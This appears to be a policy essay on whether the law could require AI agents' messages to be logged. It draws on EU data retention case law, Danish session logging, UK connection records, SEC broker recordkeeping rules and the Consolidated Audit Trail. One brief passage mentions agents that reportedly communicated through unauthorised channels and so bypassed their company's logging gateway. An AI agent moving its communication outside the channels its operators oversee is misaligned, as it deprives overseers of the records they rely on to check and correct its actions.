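EU governments pressed for the Data Retention Directive after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. Providers had to record the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, as well as the device used and the location of mobile phones. They had to keep these data for six months to two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, and each country chose its own period. They were not allowed to keep the content of communications under the directive.

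The purpose was to investigate serious crime, which each country defined for itself. National law also determined which authorities could see the records and whether they needed a court's permission.

For internet access, the directive required providers to record little more than which IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) each customer had, and when. In the Vienna booking, the traveller's provider would have kept the address of the traveller's computer that afternoon, but no record that the computer had contacted the hotel.

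The costs look modest per customer. An estimate cited in the Commission's 2011 evaluation put them at about €375,000 in the first year for an internet provider with half a million customers, and €9,870 a month after that. That is 75 cents per customer in the first year and two cents a month afterwards. Later estimates were higher. The German internet industry association eco expected a national retention law passed in 2015 to cost providers about €600 million.

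The benefit to the police is much harder to measure. The evaluation counted more than two million requests for data a year, but that figure doesn't show how often the data mattered. In *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) cite a 2020 study for the Commission in which police forces could not provide reliable figures on how often such data had been decisive. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found no sign that German police solved fewer crimes after the country's constitutional court struck down its retention law in 2010.

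However, an academic study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, published in 2026, found that crime rates fell after a country introduced retention, with a delay of at least a year. The fall seemed to come from deterrence, because people thought someone might be watching, rather than from more arrests. But many of these countries introduced retention within a few years of each other, so it is difficult to rule out other causes.

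The evidence on how long to keep data is better. Figures from 2011 suggest that about 70 percent of the data police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 percent no more than six months old. A country that kept data for two years rather than six months therefore stored four times as much to supply roughly another tenth of the data requested. The older data may still matter, because investigators often discover fraud and child abuse late.

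### Why the Court rejected general retention

The Court of Justice first asks whether a law of this kind interferes with a fundamental right. If it does, the law must leave the core of that right intact, have a legitimate aim, be capable of serving that aim, and go no further than strictly necessary.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the judges struck down the directive only because it went further than necessary. They found that keeping the records seriously interfered with privacy even if nobody looked at them, because together the records reveal where people live, where they travel and whom they know. The directive left the core of the right to privacy intact because providers did not keep the content of communications. The judges also accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, even though some criminals would use channels that left no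 records.

The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people without even a remote connection to crime. It made no exception for lawyers or others with a duty of secrecy. It also set no objective limits on access to the data, required no prior review by a court, and gave no criteria for setting the retention period within the range of six months to two years.

A judge in The Hague struck down the Dutch version of the law the following March, despite accepting that it helped solve crimes, according to *Court scraps Dutch data retention law, cites privacy concern* (2015).

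In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that EU law prohibits general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, however carefully a country controls access. Some governments had hoped that stricter access rules would be enough. The case combined a Swedish telecoms company's refusal to go on storing data with a challenge by British politicians to a UK law. In 2022 the Court also rejected a German law, even though it required providers to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for only four.

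In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case named after a French digital rights group, the Court set out what a country may still require. It relaxed the rule on IP addresses in a second case of that name in 2024, which concerned a French agency that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted files. The table adds a rough equivalent for agents:

| What providers may have to keep | For what purpose | Main conditions | Equivalent for agents |
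|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security | A serious and genuine threat, a limited but renewable period, and review by a court or independent body | Metadata on all agent traffic during such a threat |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Serious crime | Objective and non-discriminatory criteria | Metadata on agents linked to a suspected fraud |
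| Everyone's source IP addresses | Serious crime, or any crime if providers keep them strictly apart from other data | A limited period | Which customer's agent used an address at a given time |
| Users' names and contact details | Any crime | Clear rules on access | A register of agents' owners |
| Data a provider already holds, under a "quick freeze" order | Serious crime or national security | An order for particular data, with review | An order to a hotel not to delete its logs |

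Countries have stretched these exceptions. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994, so general retention there has in effect become permanent. Denmark relied on the same exception in a law that took effect at the end of March 2022. Six days later, the Court ruled in an Irish murder case that the police may not use data kept for national security to investigate ordinary crime, however serious.

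The Court may become more lenient. In a case about Belgium's retention law, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to extend the Court's 2024 reasoning beyond IP addresses. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention of traffic and location data if providers store each category separately and nobody can combine them to learn about a person's private life. Belgium's law would still fail, partly because it doesn't require this separation. Szpunar's opinion of 3 September does not bind the judges, who were then just starting their deliberations.

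### The same test for agents' messages

An EU rule requiring every company to keep the full text of its agents' messages for a year would interfere with privacy more than the directive did. The directive's records could show that the traveller had called a hotel, while the agents' messages include the need for a step-free room and the sister's nut allergy.

Keeping content would also raise a problem at the second stage, which the directive passed because it did not cover content. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the core of the right to privacy, and that no aim can justify such a violation. A logging duty might avoid this if companies held the logs and an authority could see only one conversation at a time, with a court's permission.

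It would then probably fail on necessity, for the same reasons as the directive. It would cover everyone, whether or not they were suspected of anything. Szpunar's separate stores wouldn't help, because a single sentence from the traveller's agent can contain a name, a location and a disability, and an operator can't split these between stores and keep the sentence intact.

The likely purposes of recording agent traffic are also too weak to justify retaining everyone's data. The dispute about the six steps is a civil matter, and price-fixing is an administrative offence rather than a crime in much of the EU. In 2022, the Court refused to let countries retain everyone's phone records to catch insider traders.

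Defenders of a logging duty could reply that these rulings mostly concern companies that carry other people's messages, while the hotel would be recording its own. Much agent traffic, such as a warehouse's agent ordering pallets from a supplier's agent, also has nothing to do with private life. Both points are reasonable and could support a duty limited to one industry or to trade between companies, but not one that covers all traffic, because nobody can tell in advance which conversations will turn personal.

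Reading the records would raise a further problem, because the Court allows authorities to use software to analyse everyone's traffic and location data only for national security and for a limited time. The software must use criteria set in advance, not criteria it has learned, and a person must check every hit. A language model may not meet the first requirement. The second would mean checking 200,000 false alarms a month, based on the earlier cost estimate for reading a 1 percent sample.

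A quick freeze would fit the Vienna complaint best. Once the traveller complained, a regulator could order the hotel to preserve that conversation. This would work only if the hotel had recorded it and not yet deleted it, and lawmakers would have to extend the power from serious crime to consumer disputes.

### Denmark logs every 500th packet

Denmark went well beyond the directive and required internet providers to log where their customers' traffic went. This "session logging" is the closest precedent for recording all traffic between machines, because it covered programs checking for updates as well as people reading the news.

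Computers send data over the internet in packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes. From September 2007, Danish internet providers had to record details of every 500th packet, according to IT-Pol's *The new Danish data retention law*. Each record held the source and destination IP addresses, the port numbers (which indicate the program or service at each end), the type of session and the time, but no content. Providers kept the records for a year.

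Sampling one packet in 500 still produced a very large number of records. A household that transferred 40 gigabytes a month, in packets averaging 800 bytes, would send and receive 50 million packets and leave 100,000 records. Two million such households would produce 200 billion records a month, or 2.4 trillion a year. These volumes are assumptions, roughly in line with home broadband use towards the end of the scheme. At 40 bytes each, a year's records would take up 96 terabytes and cost about $1,900 a month to store at the cloud price used in the earlier estimates.

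The police hardly used the session logs. A Justice Ministry evaluation in December 2012 cited only one case in which they had helped, a minor web-banking fraud, according to EDRi's *Danish government plans to re-introduce session logging*. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against retention, but the ministry itself also acknowledged "severe practical problems" with the logs, according to the Copenhagen Post's *Internet surveillance laws under pressure* (2013).

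One fault was that sampling every 500th packet missed most short exchanges. A long video was almost certain to appear in the log, since a gigabyte contains about 1.25 million packets and would leave about 2,500 records. But a connection of 20 packets had only a 20/500, or 4 percent, chance of being recorded. An agent's request for a hotel room might well be that short, and would then usually have left no trace.

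Records were also difficult to trace to individual customers, because providers, especially mobile ones, often put many customers behind one shared IP address. According to a 2016 British government comparison, Danish providers could record traffic at the outer edge of their networks, where they saw only the shared address. An investigator might then know the exact time and destination of a connection but not which of several hundred people had made it.

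The Danish ministry repealed session logging in June 2014, two months after the Court annulled the directive. Its stated reason was that the police had been unable to use the data, and it argued that the rest of Denmark's retention law could stay. University of Copenhagen (2021) reported that phone companies were still recording when, where and with whom every Dane communicated.

The Danish government soon proposed bringing session logging back. The new plan would have corrected the main fault by recording every connection instead of a sample, but that made it much more expensive. Providers would have had to invest an estimated sum of about a billion kroner (€134 million), and the telecoms industry objected. The government postponed the plan in March 2016 (EDRi, *Danish government postpones plans to re-introduce session logging*, 2016) and never carried it out.

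The Danish records were so badly designed that their failure is weak evidence of how useful a well-designed log would be. A shared trace identifier, as in the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, would make it possible to match records to agents, and a gateway can log every message instead of one packet in 500. A bigger worry is that the scheme ran for over five years before an official evaluation documented that it did not work. Storage was cheap and the police rarely needed the data, so nobody had much reason to test the records. A law on agent logs could reduce this risk by requiring regular trials in which an auditor tries to reconstruct a few known exchanges.

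### Britain's internet connection records

The UK tried to learn from Denmark. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary order a provider to keep internet connection records for up to twelve months, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve the order. A connection record shows which service a device contacted and when, but not which page it opened.

The Home Office argued that the Danish faults would not recur, because it would work out the technical details with each provider and reimburse reasonable costs. It expected the records to cost about £174 million over ten years. Scaling the 2016 Danish estimate to the UK's population gives about £1.2 billion. That comparison is crude, since large providers have lower costs per customer and the UK can choose which providers must take part. The Home Office had estimated that a broader plan, which Parliament never passed,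 would cost £1.8 billion over ten years.

The government introduced the records slowly, with small trials from 2019. In a review published in February 2023, the Home Office described a trial in which the National Crime Agency searched connection records for visits to websites known to contain images of child abuse. The trial identified 120 people, only four of whom the agency already knew about.

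This is a much better result than Denmark's single fraud case. The Danish police usually started with a suspect and looked for that person's traffic, whereas the agency started with a website and looked for everyone who had visited it. Such a search is possible only if the records cover people nobody suspects. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the Act in June 2023 and recommended making these searches easier for the intelligence services and the National Crime Agency. Parliament made the change in 2024.

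One trial with a well-chosen list of websites doesn't show how such searches would perform with less distinctive targets. Agents may also make the records harder to interpret. An agent that opens forty links to compare hotels leaves records of forty connections its owner never saw, and if one is to an illegal site, the record looks the same as if the owner had visited it.

The Act survived partly because the UK left the EU. After *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the government allowed access to these records only for serious crime and set up an independent office to approve most requests for communications data. It kept the power to order general retention. The UK remains subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Slovenia's blanket retention in 2024. The court ruled this way even though it had "no doubt", despite lacking empirical data, that such records could be of considerable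 importance to the police.

### The Commission tries again

Since 2014 the EU has had no common rules on data retention. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general duty to keep data for criminal investigations, while Italy in effect keeps telephone and internet traffic data for six years for use in terrorism and organised crime cases. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) describes the Commission's attempt to replace these differing national rules. In 2023 the Commission set up a group of experts, who largely agreed that the EU needs common rules on metadata. It began an impact assessment in 2025.

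The public response was mostly unfavourable. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?*, the Commission received over 5,000 replies to its first call for evidence, and many strongly opposed new retention duties.

The Commission planned to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results supported a proposal, to present one by the end of June, but it missed both dates. Ireland took over the presidency of the EU's Council in July, and its justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, was still waiting for both documents that month, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*. González Vidal and Mildebrath think a proposal has become less certain because at least one influential member state has reservations.

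Germany is preparing its own law. The government's bill would make internet access providers store IP addresses and some port numbers for three months, and would let authorities freeze certain traffic and location data for up to another three. On 16 November, Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) called on the Bundestag to reject the storage of addresses and rely on the freeze. The next day, the Cologne branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, described the bill as close to adoption.

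Police argue mainly that a freeze cannot preserve data that no longer exist. If a provider deletes its records of IP addresses after seven days and a victim reports a fraud on the tenth, an order to preserve them comes too late. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, say that providers routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for them. Both agencies also want providers to keep port numbers, which can distinguish customers who share an IP address and would have dealt with one of the Danish faults.

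Police bodies and many governments also consider targeted retention impractical, since nobody knows beforehand where a crime will happen or who will commit it. Some of the Commission's experts would let providers keep data about everyone and restrict access instead. The Court rejected that idea in 2016, so a law based on it would probably be challenged quickly.

EDRi and other civil liberties groups reply that the police can already get plenty of data that companies keep for their own purposes, and that nobody has shown that more retention would solve more crimes. The Commission states in its roadmap that 85 percent of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence, according to Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities*. But electronic evidence includes seized phones, emails and camera footage, so this figure gives little support for keeping everyone's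 metadata.

EDRi also objects to extending the rules to messaging services. The messaging app Signal hides the sender's identity even from its own servers, so it could comply only by changing its design. An agent service that uses similar encryption would also have to change its design to comply.

It is unclear whether new rules would apply to agents' gateways. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has warned against imposing retention on "all current and future data handlers", which could include gateway operators. Microsoft wants the Commission to consider exempting small firms and providers that serve only businesses. The rules would then miss much of the traffic between companies' agents, including any between the two hotels that fix prices.

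## US rules on keeping brokers' messages

Securities brokers in the US have to keep the full text of their business messages for three years. These records reveal far more than the metadata that EU law once required phone companies to keep, but the rule covers only one licensed industry, and each firm keeps only its own correspondence. A law requiring companies to log what their AI agents send to other companies would probably resemble this rule.

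### What a broker must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the two main rules in 1940. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep those records and other documents it sends or receives. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), which estimates the burden of Rule 17a-4, lists some of the records a broker must create, including a daily list of trades, a memorandum of each order, and customers' complaints.

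The current text of Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, covers the originals of all communications a broker receives and copies of all it sends "relating to its business as such", including internal memos. The broker must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. It must keep lists of trades and ledgers for six years, and minute books for as long as the firm exists.

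Suppose a broker's agent asks a bond dealer's agent for a price, bargains, and buys $2 million of bonds. The broker needs a record of the order and the trade even though no person placed the order. It must also keep the bargaining messages if messages between agents count as communications, a question the SEC has not decided.

Rule 17a-4 mostly does not cover speech. Dealers in security-based swaps must keep any recordings they make of certain phone calls, but the rule does not require them to record. The SEC has never defined the phrase "business as such", as Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) points out. In 2001 the agency said only that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, and that paper and electronic messages are treated alike.

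### Storage that nobody can alter

Until 2023, a broker that kept electronic records had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". Since January 2023, an amendment by the SEC (2022) has also allowed brokers to use a system that permits changes, if it logs every change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record.

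If someone at the bond dealer tried to change a stored quote from 98.2 to 98.7, the older kind of storage would block the change. The newer kind would allow it but keep both prices and the editor's name. A hash chain like Sharif's would reveal that the quote had changed, but the original price would have to come from another copy. The SEC's audit trail therefore requires more than the tamper-evident logs proposed for agents.

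An audit-trail system may be cheaper than the unalterable storage it replaced. The SEC puts the cost of maintaining unalterable storage at $1.2 million a year, compared with $120,000 for a large broker's audit-trail system. The higher figure comes from a petition by trade associations that wanted the rule changed, so the real difference may be smaller.

Regulators must also have access to the records, so a senior executive or an outside company has to promise in writing to provide them. A cloud company that stores the records may instead promise only not to obstruct access, provided the broker can open them without its help. If the cloud company has to decrypt the records, it must promise to hand them over itself. A broker would therefore find it harder than a Vienna hotel to lock itself out of its own logs by giving someone else the decryption keys.

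### What the rule costs

The SEC counted 3,298 registered brokers in August 2025 and estimated that each spends 254 hours a year preserving the records required of all brokers. The 2,424 firms with retail customers each spend another 1,623 hours keeping information about those customers, so each needs roughly one full-time employee for record preservation. The industry total is 4.77 million hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025). At the SEC's rate of $78 an hour, that comes to $372 million. The SEC estimates storage costs at only $5,000 a firm, or $16.5 million for the industry.

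The SEC's estimate of storage costs looks much too low. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a survey by the main trade association for brokers, firms reported spending between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storing communications. One firm at the top of that range would spend more than twice what the SEC estimates for the whole industry. The survey was small and informal, and SIFMA used it to argue for lighter rules, but the SEC's estimate would still be too low even if the reported costs were greatly exaggerated.

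Large firms told SIFMA that they kept 28 million messages on a typical weekday, or 7 billion over a year of 250 working days. SIFMA's letter gives a yearly total of over a trillion, which does not follow from the daily figure. If messages averaged 50 kilobytes with attachments, three years of messages would fill about a petabyte and cost roughly $250,000 a year to store at the cloud price used earlier. Most of what firms pay presumably goes on archiving software, search and extra copies.

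Some of the expense comes from keeping messages the rule does not cover. In the survey, 44 percent of firms said they had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they did not need, even where they had a policy for destroying documents. Firms have a reason to keep too much, since deleting the wrong message may bring a penalty and keeping extra ones adds only storage costs. A vague duty to log agents' messages would give companies the same reason to keep everything, which in Europe would conflict with data minimisation.

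### Why the state can require such records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks, customers and a civil liberties group argued that the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 violated the amendment by making banks keep copies of customers' cheques. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three. It reasoned that making a bank keep records is not a search, because the government still needs a subpoena or similar legal process to see them.

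The banks also objected that the law made them work for the government. The Court replied that a bank is a party to the cheques it handles and has its own interest in them. It also did not think the cost was unreasonable. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on microfilming in 1971, when it earned $178 million. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that a person's cheques reveal their doctors, political allies and religion.

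An argument similar to Douglas's persuaded the EU's Court of Justice forty years later to object to retention itself. Under *Shultz*, however, most of the constitutional protection applies when the government asks to see the records. A general logging duty would therefore have a better chance of being upheld in the US than in the EU.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The city required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to keep the register for 90 days. An owner who refused an inspection could be jailed for up to six months. The Court ruled this way because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the officer's demand before facing a penalty. The hotels had not challenged the duty to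 keep the register, and that duty survived.

If the traveller had booked in Los Angeles instead of Vienna, a law requiring the hotel to log its agent's messages would probably be upheld under *Shultz*. A provision letting any police officer read the log on demand would be struck down under *Patel*. The conversation might get more protection than a hotel register because it contains more information. In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for phone location histories, even though a phone company held them.

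In *Patel*, the Court left an exception for closely regulated industries, which officials may inspect without this kind of review. It listed four that it had recognised: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Broking is not on the list, but the Exchange Act allows the SEC to examine a registered broker's records at any time, and Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to produce them immediately. Lawmakers could attach a similar condition to a licence for running certain agents, though most companies that use agents need no such licence today.

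### People who run their own agents

The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop at home can therefore sometimes refuse to hand over a log because it would incriminate them. Companies, including brokers and banks, cannot refuse on this ground because they do not have this right.

The Supreme Court held in 1948, in a case about a fruit wholesaler under wartime price controls, that the right against self-incrimination does not protect business records that the law requires a person to keep. Twenty years later it limited this exception to records that serve a regulatory purpose, are of a kind people customarily keep, and have some "public aspects". A log in which a home user's agent discusses a rash or a divorce would hardly meet the last two conditions. The government also could not easily argue that the user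 had created the log voluntarily, since the law would have required it.

The Fourth Amendment also protects the home most strongly, so police would generally need a warrant to search a laptop there. No court seems to have ruled on a law that makes private individuals record their own software's messages, and much of the outcome would depend on whether the law covered only commercial dealings.

These protections do not cover other people's copies. If the traveller's home agent writes to a hotel, the hotel's log still contains the request, and a court can order the hotel to produce it. A duty on companies alone would miss traffic between two agents that both run on private computers.

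### Messages on private phones

The SEC found large gaps in many brokers' message archives, even though brokers had been keeping messages for decades. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees of J.P. Morgan Securities discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of these messages. They included managing directors and supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules. When the firm answered subpoenas in other investigations, it often did not search personal devices, so investigators unknowingly worked from incomplete evidence.

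The firm admitted the facts in December 2021. It paid the SEC $125 million and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, another $75 million. The SEC then asked other firms to collect messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders, and found the same practice nearly everywhere. These were some of the resulting settlements:

| Date | Firms | Penalties paid to the SEC |
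|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | J.P. Morgan Securities | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley at $125 million each | $1.1 billion |
| August 2023 | 11 firms, including Wells Fargo's at $125 million | $289 million |
| August 2024 | 26 firms | $393 million |
| September 2024 | Qatalyst Partners, which had reported itself | None |
| January 2025 | 12 firms | $63 million |

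SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) counts over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion, or about $24 million a case. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025) counts over 100 firms, probably because some cases involved more than one firm.

Many of the firms also had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies, training, monitoring and discipline, and to judge whether staff were likely to use the approved messaging tools. That judgment mattered because most firms already banned private messaging for business, but staff used it anyway, often because clients did.

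The archives had correctly stored whatever passed through them, so checking their contents for errors would not have revealed that other messages were missing. A client's phone might hold the other half of a missing conversation, and an archived email might contain a phrase such as "text me". Auditors of agents' logs could look for the same two kinds of evidence.

Companies have more control over their agents than over their employees' phones because they can block connections that bypass the gateway. However, the ICO's enquiries concerned agents that had reportedly used unauthorised channels. An employee who wants no record can also avoid the broker's gateway by asking a personal agent at home.

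### Whether the penalties were too high

The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, called the penalties against its members "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). The institute quotes the present SEC, whose leadership changed in 2025, as saying that the cases "identified no direct investor harm". SIFMA says that two commissioners had already criticised the settlements in 2024 because they revealed only recordkeeping and related administrative failures. SIFMA also says that the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to prevent private messaging, but Qatalyst's settlement suggests that firms could get credit for reporting themselves.

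The SEC obtained many of the messages from the phones it sampled, so the lack of proven harm is some evidence that most of the messages were routine. It is weaker evidence about deleted messages. At Senvest, a fund manager that paid $6.5 million in April 2024, some staff, including senior officers, had set their phones to delete messages after 30 days.

A penalty based only on proven harm would also give firms a reason to destroy the proof. If a missing message would have exposed a $50 million fraud, and regulators notice one in five such gaps, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to make deletion unprofitable on average. This reasoning supports large penalties for deliberate concealment, but it applies much less strongly where bankers texted clients for convenience and the firm tried to stop them.

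### The industry's request for narrower rules

In October 2025 SIFMA asked the SEC to limit the duty to written messages that deal with the substance of a broker's securities business. According to Gibson Dunn, the duty for brokers would then cover messages to customers and among registered staff. Firms would no longer have to keep emojis or notes such as "I am running late". A firm with reasonable procedures would have a safe harbour, so one missing message would not by itself put it in breach. Firms would still have to supervise staff, and could store more messages if they wished.

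SIFMA argues that the original rules covered formal letters but not conversation, and that text messages often replace short phone calls. This is a fair point about the rule's history, but the SEC argues in its supporting statement that without Rule 17a-4 it would be "impossible" to tell whether a firm that chose not to keep records had obeyed the rules against fraud and manipulation.

The currency-rigging cases of the 2010s show why messages to people other than customers can matter. Traders at rival banks had coordinated their trades in a chat room they called "the Cartel". The transcripts helped lead four banks to plead guilty in 2015 to conspiring to manipulate prices. A rule limited to messages with customers would not have required banks to keep those messages, though spot currency trading fell outside the SEC's rules anyway. A New York jury acquitted three of the traders in 2018, so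 even a full transcript did not settle what they had agreed.

The SEC seems inclined to narrow its rules. Its July 2026 agenda listed a proposal to clarify "business as such" and another to amend the recordkeeping rule for investment advisers, both with a target date of October 2026. Sidley notes that the agenda labels both as deregulatory. Neither appeared in the SEC's rulemaking index on 18 November, although other proposals with the same target date did, such as new custody rules for advisers. The delay may mean little, since most lawyers in the field do not regard the agenda's dates as meaningful, according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026).

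### Whether agents' messages are records

SIFMA also wants the SEC to exclude everything people type into AI tools and the tools produce. It argues that such text is not communication between natural persons. If the SEC agreed, the broker in the bond example could discard the whole negotiation between the two agents and keep only the order and the trade.

Neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, has settled the question. *AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan, Business Law Today, June 2026) describes a hypothetical compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure and keeps no record of the exchange. The procedure is defective, and FINRA asks who wrote it.

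One argument for the officer is that a prompt is a command to software, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, and firms do not keep those as communications. Another is that a procedure for supervising staff is not part of the firm's "business as such", which is trading securities. The rule also specifically mentions internal memos, which may imply that it excludes other one-sided writing.

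The second of these arguments has become harder to make. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a claim by the broker Arete Wealth that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. Arete had also argued unsuccessfully that it did not have to keep certain texts about compliance and outside sales.

On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan argue that an exchange with a chatbot reads like a conversation and can show how carefully a firm made a decision, just as an internal memo can. FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells the public as the firm's own communication. They also suggest that a prompt is an indirect message to the AI company's employees, some of whom may read it. This argument seems the weakest, because it would make almost any use of an online service count as correspondence.

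FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, states that existing rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing apply to AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must also have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. *GenAI* adds that firms "may want to consider" storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use, having people check the results, tracking what agents do and limiting their access. Some summaries overstate what the report requires. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, states that FINRA's observations create no new requirements, and lists agents that carry out trades among the types that firms are exploring.

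A message between two firms' agents has a stronger claim to be a record than an employee's prompt. Rule 17a-4 covers what the "member, broker or dealer" sends, and that is usually a company. SIFMA's condition that natural persons take part is not in the text. A defender of that condition could reply that brokers' computers exchanged orders and quotes automatically long before language models, and that few people would call that correspondence. The likely position today differs by type of message:

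| Message | Must the broker keep it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's conversation with a customer about investments | Yes, under FINRA's guidance on communications |
| Bargaining between the broker's agent and the bond dealer's agent | Probably, but no regulator has said so |
| An employee's prompt asking for a draft procedure | Unsettled |
| Text passed between sub-agents in one program | Unsettled, with a stronger case for treating it as a software command |
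| The resulting order and trade | Yes, under Rule 17a-3 |

Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, reports that firms are moving towards treating exchanges with AI as records, and recommends this for anything tied to customer information. Some firms go further in identifying who did what. The bank BNY, for example, has given 134 "digital employees" their own logins and a human manager each. But Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, describe lawyers and compliance staff who are reluctant to delay internal uses of AI and often accept the risk. Some firms compromise by keeping the text for longer in their ordinary office software, outside the archive that meets the SEC's standard.

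Logging only the approved tools could repeat the problem with private phones, because staff who dislike the monitoring may turn to unapproved tools. A firm that logs nothing has no evidence when FINRA asks who wrote the procedure. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to restrict business use to approved tools that keep both prompts and responses.

If the SEC decided that agents' messages are records, brokers would have to be able to produce them in a form people can read, as Rule 17a-4 already requires for electronic archives. Text would meet that requirement, but a key-value cache passed from one model to another would not, so a broker whose agents communicated that way would have to make them write text as well.

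## The US database of every stock order

US brokers keep their message archives in-house, but they and the exchanges also report every order for stocks and listed options to one shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Computers send most of these orders to other computers, so CAT is probably the closest thing to an industry-wide record of machine-to-machine traffic. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day.

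### Why the SEC ordered it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. US regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of this "flash crash".

Investigators had to work from several partial records. The SEC could ask brokers for completed trades through a system known as the blue sheets, but this left out orders that never led to a trade. FINRA kept an audit trail for stocks, and the options exchanges kept another. The SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes analysis across markets at that time as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Investigators had to convert the records into one format and match them, sometimes without any identifier in common.

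The SEC proposed a single database 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule in July 2012. It made the exchanges and FINRA build the system through a jointly owned company, now called CAT LLC. They replaced their first contractor with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019 and reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

Even a complete CAT would have shown only part of what happened that afternoon. The official report traced the crash to a large sale of stock-index futures, which CAT does not cover because another agency regulates them. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing futures orders he meant to cancel.

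### One order through the system

Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares for at most $20 each. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange fills 600 shares, and the investor cancels the rest. The main reports would look roughly like this, with shortened identifiers:

| Seconds after 10:00 | Who reports | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
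| 0.010 | Broker A | Receives the investor's order | A17 and a customer code |
| 0.014 | Broker A | Sends the order to broker B | A17, R5 |
| 0.009 | Broker B | Receives the order | R5, B88 |
| 0.021 | Broker B | Sends the order to the exchange | B88, R9 |
| 0.022 | Exchange | Receives the order | R9, X3 |
| 0.023 | Exchange | Fills 600 shares | X3 |
| 4.100 | Exchange | Cancels 400 shares | X3 |

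Reports have fixed fields for the stock's symbol, price, size, whether the customer is buying or selling, the type of order, how long it stays valid and any special instructions. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the method of joining reports a "daisy chain". Software matches the R5 in broker A's report with the R5 in broker B's, follows B88 to R9, and so on. It then gives the chain one number, so an investigator can retrieve the order's history in a single search.

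The trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for agents serves a similar purpose, but it normally stays the same along the whole chain. In the daisy chain, each firm needs to share an identifier only with the next one. This lets the operator of the database follow a customer from firm to firm without giving the companies a common number they could use to do the same.

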